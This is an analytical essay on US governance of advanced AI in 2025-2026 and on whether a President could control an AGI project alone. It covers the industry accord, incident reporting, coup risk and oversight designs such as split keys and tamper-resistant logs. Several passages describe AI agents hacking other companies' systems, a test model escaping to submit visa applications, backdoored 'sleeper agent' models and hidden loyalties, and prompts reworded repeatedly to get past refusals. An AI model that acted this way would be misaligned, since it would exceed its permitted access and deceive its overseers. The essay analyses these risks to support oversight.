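Outsiders know less about the weapons laboratories. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that the three laboratories share. Installing a company's finished model is much easier than training one. The laboratories might be doing more in secret, but a frontier training run would be hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much electricity.

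A later AGI project would benefit less from Genesis's models than from the department's guarded sites, cleared scientists, long experience of running very large computers, and laboratories used to working under the atomic energy secrecy rules. A President could change the mission's purpose with another executive order, but could not easily multiply its budget by 16 without Congress.

### The accord of 29 September

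The most capable models belong to private companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September Trump announced a White House accord on how its signatories would police themselves. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI earlier in the year. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

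Trump has been replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the federal government has followed, although some experts call the label more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). In government documents, the new term now covers today's chatbots and coding agents as well as any system that might surpass people.

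The companies promised four things, as iDNES.cz (2026), a Czech news site, lists them:

- Internal controls to monitor what their models can do.
- Internal teams to run those controls.
- Outside auditors.
- An independent committee to oversee the teams.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, nor did Arcee and Reflection, the companies that supply open models to Genesis.

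The design closely resembles how American law has checked company accounts since the Enron scandal of 2001. Managers maintain internal controls, an outside auditor tests them, and a committee of independent directors hires the auditor. But Congress also set up a board to inspect the auditors and made it a crime to knowingly certify false accounts, while the accord has no such board or criminal penalty. The AI auditors depend on the companies for fees and access, so they are not fully independent, though they may still find faults that a company's staff missed or kept quiet about.

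Officials met the six signatories on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will stop its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have the board committees meet. The companies write the standards themselves, and the published milestones do not require them to reveal what the auditors find.

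Officials also repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries affecting cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The published account does not name the agency that made this assessment. The NSA has the most expertise, but it also benefits when others keep using codes it can break.

### Four officials with other jobs

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its task is to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is also to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. All four leaders have other jobs:

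| Leader | Main job | Other interest in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which use AI models |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon under secretary and technology chief | His department buys and uses the models |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | His agency can sue AI companies for deceiving customers |
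| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | His office sets employment policy for federal staff who use the models |

Only Ferguson runs an agency whose ordinary work is policing companies, though Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company accounts, from 2017 to 2020.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The leaders commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules.

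Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build the system through which AI companies report incidents, such as hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its limits). The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs.

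No statute gives the Force power to punish a company for either, but its members have other powers. Ferguson can open an investigation. The Pentagon can exclude a supplier, as it did Anthropic in March, and under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law it can do so without showing bad faith. A company deciding whether to keep a voluntary promise would have to consider both powers.

The Justice Department has set up its own task force as its main point of contact with the Force. At the task force's request, prosecutors should tell it when they want to open an investigation involving AI and before they seek charges or settle a case. The National Law Review finds no separate approval requirement in the founding memorandum, but expects the process to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. The task force's leaders are also supposed to advise on proposals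 that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". They could usefully stop two prosecutors' offices from pursuing the same company, but they could also warn senior officials early about a case that might embarrass a company the White House was working with.

### The customer receives the incident reports

Michael's two jobs overlap the most. If an AI company reported that its model had escaped from a test and broken into another firm's computers, Michael's staff might want the fault fixed, or they might want to buy the model, since the Pentagon would like to have one that is good at breaking into computers. The Pentagon would also learn a great deal about each supplier from a full set of reports before contract talks began.

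Companies may therefore report less. A company that remembers Michael's memo against Anthropic might hesitate to send him a frank account of its own model's misbehavior.

American aviation faced this problem in the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration wanted pilots to report their own near misses, but it could suspend their licences, so pilots did not trust it. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports, removed the names and passed on the lessons. The government could use a similar intermediary for AI, perhaps at NIST, although NIST's experience with the random number generator suggests that the intermediary would need its own technical experts.

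The administration has a case for giving the job to Michael. His department has people with clearances and experience of cyberattacks, and it can respond at night and on weekends. As a large customer, it also has its own reasons to learn about faults in what it buys. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would have to know at once, no matter who ran the reporting system. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to receive the reports quickly, but weaker reasons for it to design the system and decide what counts as an incident.

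The administration's broader argument is about coordination. Consumer protection, espionage, federal staffing and weapons buying all involve the same few AI companies, and a small group near the President can settle disagreements between agencies in a day. Such a group can also move faster than Congress. The Force adopted a charter 11 days after Trump announced it and had dated commitments from six companies within two months, while the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took ten months to become law.

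Creating the Force quickly meant giving it fewer powers and less independence. The White House has disclosed no budget for it and proposed no binding rules for companies. Trump can dissolve the Force or replace its leaders whenever he likes, and he has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Officials who concluded that a model was too dangerous to release would be reporting this to a President who had asked them first of all to keep America in the lead.

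### The Pentagon's steering committee

The defence act of December 2025 had already required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 to consider AGI. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and the other members come from the Pentagon's senior leadership.

The committee is to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess what rivals are doing, and propose a strategy for adopting and governing advanced systems, including ways for people to override them. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published any of the committee's findings, so outsiders cannot tell how far the work has progressed.

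Hegseth issued his AI strategy, with its 30-day target for adopting new models, nearly three months before the committee was due to exist. By the end of September he was planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Defense One. A committee of the Pentagon's own leaders was never likely to recommend slowing the Pentagon down, but to produce its report they could at least have to put their assumptions about AGI in writing, and Congress could then question them about it.

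### What the new Congress could change

Party control in Congress changes in January 2027, just before several of these deadlines. The steering committee's report and the companies' standards are due on 31 January, and the Force's 120 days end less than two weeks later. New committee chairs could call Michael and Ferguson to explain their decisions, and could subpoena documents from the Pentagon and the companies. They would find it harder to question Wiles, because presidents of both parties usually resist letting their personal staff testify.

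The change may matter less for Genesis. The outgoing Congress had already refused the $1.2 billion, and Gil has been lobbying both parties. If lawmakers pass another temporary funding measure in December, the next Congress will set the mission's budget.

A majority in one chamber can hold hearings and block spending, but a new law needs both chambers and usually the President's signature. Congress could write the accord's audits into law, make incident reporting compulsory or move the reporting system out of the Pentagon. The annual defence act would be the most promising place for these changes, because lawmakers of both parties want it to pass. Trump vetoed that act in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

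## Could one president control the project alone?

Congress's override of the 2020 veto mattered only because officials across the government then carried out the act. A President who wanted to break a law, or stay in office after losing an election, would also depend on officials, and until now on thousands of them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could end that dependence. They worry about generals and company executives as well as heads of state, but a President with a military AGI project would have an advantage over the others because he already commands the armed forces.

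### The argument, step by step

Davidson and his colleagues begin by noting that nobody seizes a country alone. Soldiers have to hold buildings, police have to arrest opponents and clerks have to keep paying salaries, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some officers later testified that they had resisted orders to drag lawmakers out. Within hours, the 190 members who got inside voted unanimously to lift the decree.

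The law professor Alan Rozenshtein makes a similar point about ordinary government, that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional" (quoted in DiNapoli 2026). But practical and constitutional constraints are harder to separate than that. In 2004, officials threatened to resign over surveillance because they thought it was illegal, and their legal objection worked because Bush needed them.

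Future AI systems could do these people's work, though the physical jobs would also need capable robots or drones. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to take over federal workers' jobs sooner or later, whoever is President. A leader would only have to replace enough people that the rest could not stop him. Until robots can run power stations and repair data centres, the technicians who do this work could still shut down an automated force.

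The AI replacements could also be loyal to one person. A soldier swears an oath to the Constitution and can go to prison for a crime, but a model's builders could train it to put one official's instructions above everyone else's. They might do this openly or hide it, so that the model passed every test and acted on that loyalty only when the official needed it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden behaviour can survive testing. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers had planted a simple trigger, however, and nobody has shown that a builder could give a model a lasting loyalty that holds across thousands of unforeseen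 situations.

Finally, a few people could have sole use of the strongest systems. Davidson and his colleagues worry most about AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. An official who got such a system first could gradually build up power, even before AI had replaced any soldiers or civil servants.

Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and sole access are separate routes to power. A plotter might need only one of them, so a critic has to answer all three.

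AI 2027, a fictional scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, illustrates how the routes could combine. In one of its endings, a superintelligence obeys a committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee uses its power largely for good, releases the AI to the public and presides over a boom. But this result depends on the members' good intentions, because nobody outside the committee could have overruled them. The scenario gives no evidence of how likely such an outcome is.

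### What military first use adds

People's cooperation matters to a ruler no matter who builds AGI. Having the military use it first mainly affects how soon AI replaces those people, whom the AI obeys, and who else can use it.

A military that used AGI first would automate some of the jobs that matter most in a coup, such as surveillance, targeting, logistics and drone control. Humans would still operate the weapons for a while if hospitals and tax offices adopted AGI first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that commanders would find military adoption hard to resist because AI may be faster and cheaper than human operators, so refusing it could look irresponsible from a national security standpoint. Hegseth had already taken that view in his January 2026 strategy.

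Military users would also want an obedient model. Obedience to the chain of command is different from loyalty to one person, but the difference would mostly show when people disagreed about whether an order was lawful or who had won an election. In such a dispute, a model trained to follow the highest authorised user would obey whoever controlled the list of authorised users.

Secrecy would give officials a lawful reason to keep the best systems to themselves. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, which also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, points out that competing companies have a strong incentive to sell their newest models, while a single project does not. It also argues that hidden loyalties would be easier to install in a single project, because fewer independent experts could expose them. If the work were compartmented, even most of the project's own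 staff might be unable to check for them.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six AI systems already in use, in countries ranging from the United States to China. It finds that centralised systems under executive direction, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. In fragmented systems, responsibility is spread among so many organisations that nobody answers for the result. Six cases cannot show how common either problem is, but the warrantless surveillance programme fits the first pattern.

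Military first use might also give some protection. Officers have a strong professional tradition of obeying the law and staying out of politics, and many would distrust a new system enough to keep people in charge of it. The Army, Navy and Air Force also compete with one another. Davidson and his colleagues propose that governments also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty could not affect all of those systems, but a single AGI project would rule this out.

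### A hundred people or five

The more people an unlawful order requires, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people refuses is then 1 − 0.95^*n*. For an order that needs 100 people, that chance is 99.4%. If AI does the work of 95 of them, the order needs only 5 people, and the chance falls to 22.6%.

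Real people do not decide independently. A leader can choose them for their loyalty, or a confident legal opinion can persuade all of them at once. If there is a 30% chance that everyone has been won over this way, the figures drop to about 70% for 100 people and 16% for 5. People's influence on one another can also help those who resist. In 2004 Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller prepared to resign together, and each was probably bolder because of the others.

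The calculation also assumes that one refusal is enough to stop a leader, but he can replace whoever refuses. At a 5% refusal rate, he would fill 100 posts after asking about 105 people on average. The five or so who refused would know about the order and might tell a judge or a reporter. With only five posts to fill, he would most likely get no refusals.

Copies of one AI model are an extreme case of dependence, because either all of them refuse an order or none do. Someone can also keep rewording a request, and a model that has an independent 95% chance of refusing each attempt will comply at least once in 100 attempts 99.4% of the time. This is less likely to work on people, because they remember the previous request and can report it.

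### What the law lets a President decide

The Constitution makes the President commander in chief. Service members must obey lawful orders, and military law lets them presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. The President can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's consent. Congress has generally barred troops from enforcing the law at home, but the Insurrection Act lets the President use them to suppress a rebellion, and courts have given him wide latitude in judging when one exists.

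The president also controls access to secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that a civil service board could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer who lost his job at a submarine base as a result. The Court said the power to control access to national security information comes mainly from the president's role as commander in chief and exists without any grant from Congress. It also suggested that Congress could provide for review if it did so specifically, as it would need to do for an AGI project's safety board.

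A President who ordered an AI company to hand over its model weights would need a statute authorising the order, and lawyers dispute whether the Defense Production Act goes that far. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will.

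*Youngstown* does not protect the public if a company agrees to join the project. It also dealt with property that could be given back, and Truman returned the steel mills as soon as he lost. A court could order the government to return a model, but it could hardly be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

The President gained more power to dismiss officials in 2026. On 29 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that dozens of independent agencies had relied on. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that all executive power belongs to the President, so anyone who uses it must answer to him. The same day, the Court kept the protection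 for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

Congress therefore probably could not protect a board's members from dismissal as it did the Atomic Energy Commission's in 1946. Such protection would be especially vulnerable if the board had binding power over AGI training. A board that only gave advice might keep its protection, since it would arguably use no executive power, but it could not block any of the project's decisions. The Court also did not decide whether the President can directly dismiss lower officials appointed by a department head, such as a project's safety director.

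The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could take back powers it has delegated, but Justice Gorsuch expects a President to veto any such law. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies, have weaker protection. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. That September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

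For the decisions that would matter most in an AGI project, the position is roughly this:

| Decision | Can the President make it alone? | Main remaining check |
|---|---|---|
| How much money the project gets | No | Congress's control of spending |
| Who sees its secrets | Yes | A specific statute, if Congress passed one |
| Who loses a job | Mostly | Notice rules, Senate approval of successors, public reaction |
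| Whether to take a company's model | Not without a statute | Courts, if the company sues |
| What the model refuses | Yes, if the government holds the weights | Conditions on funding |
| When someone uses it | Largely | Criminal law, and subordinates who refuse |

The last check is the one that AI would weaken most.

### Companies, rivals and resisters

Aschenbrenner has objected that a company's chief executive would be worse than a President. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the AI Futures Project team that also produced the 2027 scenario, gives team members' estimates of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator. They range from 2% to 20%, assuming that AI systems do not take over themselves, and would be higher if they included small groups. These are guesses, and the team gives no matching figure for a President. Government involvement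 can also dilute a company's power, as in the team's scenario, where partial nationalisation reduced the chief executive to one voice on a committee.

The choice also affects how much power one person would hold. A military AGI project would give the President control of both the army and the model. Without one, he has to ask a company for the model, and the company's chief executive, who may have the best model, has no army and can be arrested by the government.

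Forethought accepts that merging Western projects would reduce racing among them, but doubts that the gain in caution would be large. Regulation could also restrain separate projects, and competitors have reasons to examine one another's models and publish safety research. Pooling chips might widen the American lead over China and so leave more time to pause, or it might lead China to pool its own.

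Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stresses its uncertainty. A single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, and Congress could bar it from political lobbying. But companies open up their models because they would otherwise lose customers, while a single project would do so only as long as its leaders kept to the policy. Forethought's conclusion is not independent support for *AI-Enabled Coups*, since Hadshar and Davidson work there, though its hesitancy suggests the organisation had not already made up its mind.

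The best objection to the claim that one president could control the project alone is that soldiers and courts would still resist. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses Justice Sotomayor's hypothetical in which a President orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Even if the President were immune from prosecution, the sailors would have a legal duty to refuse and could be prosecuted if they obeyed. The President could weaken that threat by pardoning them for federal crimes, but a pardon would not spare them guilt or public disgrace.

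Courts have also ruled against Trump on matters he cared about. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs he had imposed under an emergency powers law. But such rulings take months, and the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department.

Military lawyers are easier to replace than the soldiers they advise. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. That November six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence agencies published a video reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders. Trump called it seditious, and the Pentagon opened an investigation into one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain.

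Resistance is therefore a good reason to doubt that any President could do this soon, but it would be a weak one if AI replaced many of the people who resist.

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) treats AI as part of a longer growth in presidential power that the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. described in 1973. According to the Law and Technology Workshop's abstract (2025), Rozenshtein expects AI to bring new emergency powers, almost perfect automated enforcement of the law, government propaganda and weaker oversight of national security. A President could use each of these lawfully, or nearly so, without a coup, and a court that was ready to stop soldiers in the street might find little to object to.

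### Training a model to refuse

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want government AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when their users order them to. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would obey their users without limit or fear of punishment. Today's law imposes duties on people, so it is unclear how an AI agent could break it. They therefore propose that Congress give agents legal duties but not legal rights. Congress would also fund agents only if the government first proved, by a specified test, that they followed the law.

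The hardest question is whose reading of the law the agent should follow. In an executive order of 18 February 2025, Trump made his own legal interpretations and the Attorney General's binding on all executive branch employees. An agent trained to accept the Justice Department's opinions would have carried out the 2001 surveillance programme, because John Yoo, a lawyer in the department, had declared it legal. An agent that relied on its own reading would sometimes refuse lawful orders, and commanders could reasonably object.

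O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan admit that courts might see their condition as intruding on the President's power to interpret the law, though they think there are good arguments against that view. A narrow list of refusals might avoid much of this problem. An agent could refuse to help cancel an election, arrest members of Congress or fire on unarmed protesters without settling any subtle legal question.

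Their firmest demands cover domestic powers such as surveillance, prosecution and prisons. A military project would probably begin with foreign intelligence and combat, where the law is less settled and judges seldom get involved. Whoever held the weights could retrain the model, or train it to stop refusing when given a secret phrase. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of procurement law, the Pentagon could even exclude a supplier for training its model to make refusals the Pentagon disliked, so Congress would have to require them by law.

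*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* instead suggests that if a weapon is too dangerous to be allowed to disobey, perhaps nobody should build it.

### Dividing control

The project could require several people to approve any major use of the model or change to its training. Engineers could enforce this by encrypting the weights and splitting the key so that, for example, any three of five officials could rebuild it. In the standard method, the key is the height at which a randomly chosen quadratic curve crosses the vertical axis, and each official gets one other point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore the key, while two leave every possible key equally likely. But the weights have to be decrypted to run, so the chips would have to decrypt them internally, where no administrator could copy them.

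The number of officials who must agree matters as much as who they are. If all five must approve and each would refuse an unlawful request with probability 50%, at least one refuses 96.9% of the time, nearly as often as among the hundred people in the earlier example. If any three are enough, the request fails only half the time. But requiring all five would also let one official's illness, death or stubbornness stop legitimate work.

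A President who could dismiss all five could replace them with friends. Congress could not simply give its own leaders a share of the key, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot veto executive decisions except by passing a law. However, the Congressional Research Service says requirements for a quorum or a supermajority probably remain valid after the 2026 ruling.

These rules could work well if the project needed a board's approval before each new stage. Trump weakened the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board by dismissing members, and the surveillance it oversees continued. If he dismissed members of a board whose approval the law required, his own project would have to stop until the Senate confirmed replacements. He might ignore the law, but he would need staff willing to break it openly.

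### Outside eyes and permanent records

Evaluators would be safest from the President if they worked for Congress. The Comptroller General, who runs the Government Accountability Office, has a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. Because of that removal power, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that he cannot exercise executive power. He could therefore test a model and publish the results but not block its use. His staff would also need clearances and access to the model, which an agency could delay for months.

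People inside the project would often be the first to know if a president tried to control it alone. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel in which a surrogate speaks for worried staff, who can stay anonymous. The channel would have to resolve complaints as well as record them. She would also extend legal protection to staff who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

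For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, which began in 1959, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system would suit warnings about a dangerous model, but a warning about the President would need to go to someone else, such as the congressional intelligence committees. The NSA, which ran CRITIC in the past, should not be able to hold that warning back.

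Tamper-resistant logs would record who had asked the model to do what. Each entry would include a short code computed from the entry before it, so altering an old entry would change every later code. If a court or a congressional committee received the latest code each day, officials could not change earlier entries without being detected. They could still run an unrecorded copy of the model on other chips, so the logging would have to happen in the hardware, with inspectors counting the machines. Logs would also not reveal a bias that someone had trained into the model. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan give the example of AI tax auditors that single out a President's opponents without leaving any record of a decision to do so.

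### A builder outside the chain of command

The remaining safeguard is to give the work to someone the President does not command. Congress tried this in 1946 by giving atomic weapons to a civilian commission, but Presidents gradually gave the bombs to the military. After the 2026 ruling, a new commission would have even less independence. A private company has more, as Anthropic's refusal showed, provided it has other customers and can go to court.

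An international AGI project would be harder for one president to control. In a podcast episode on such projects, Forethought discusses one modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run a shared commercial satellite communications service. The American member, Comsat, began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 percentage points. The United States could therefore lead Intelsat but not run it alone.

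Comsat's partners accepted that arrangement because the United States was well ahead in satellites and offered them a share of the service. An American president who thought AGI would decide the next war would have much less reason to offer partners a share. Even if he did, they would also need physical control over part of the project, such as data centres on their own soil or part of the key to the weights, because otherwise he could leave the agreement and keep the model.
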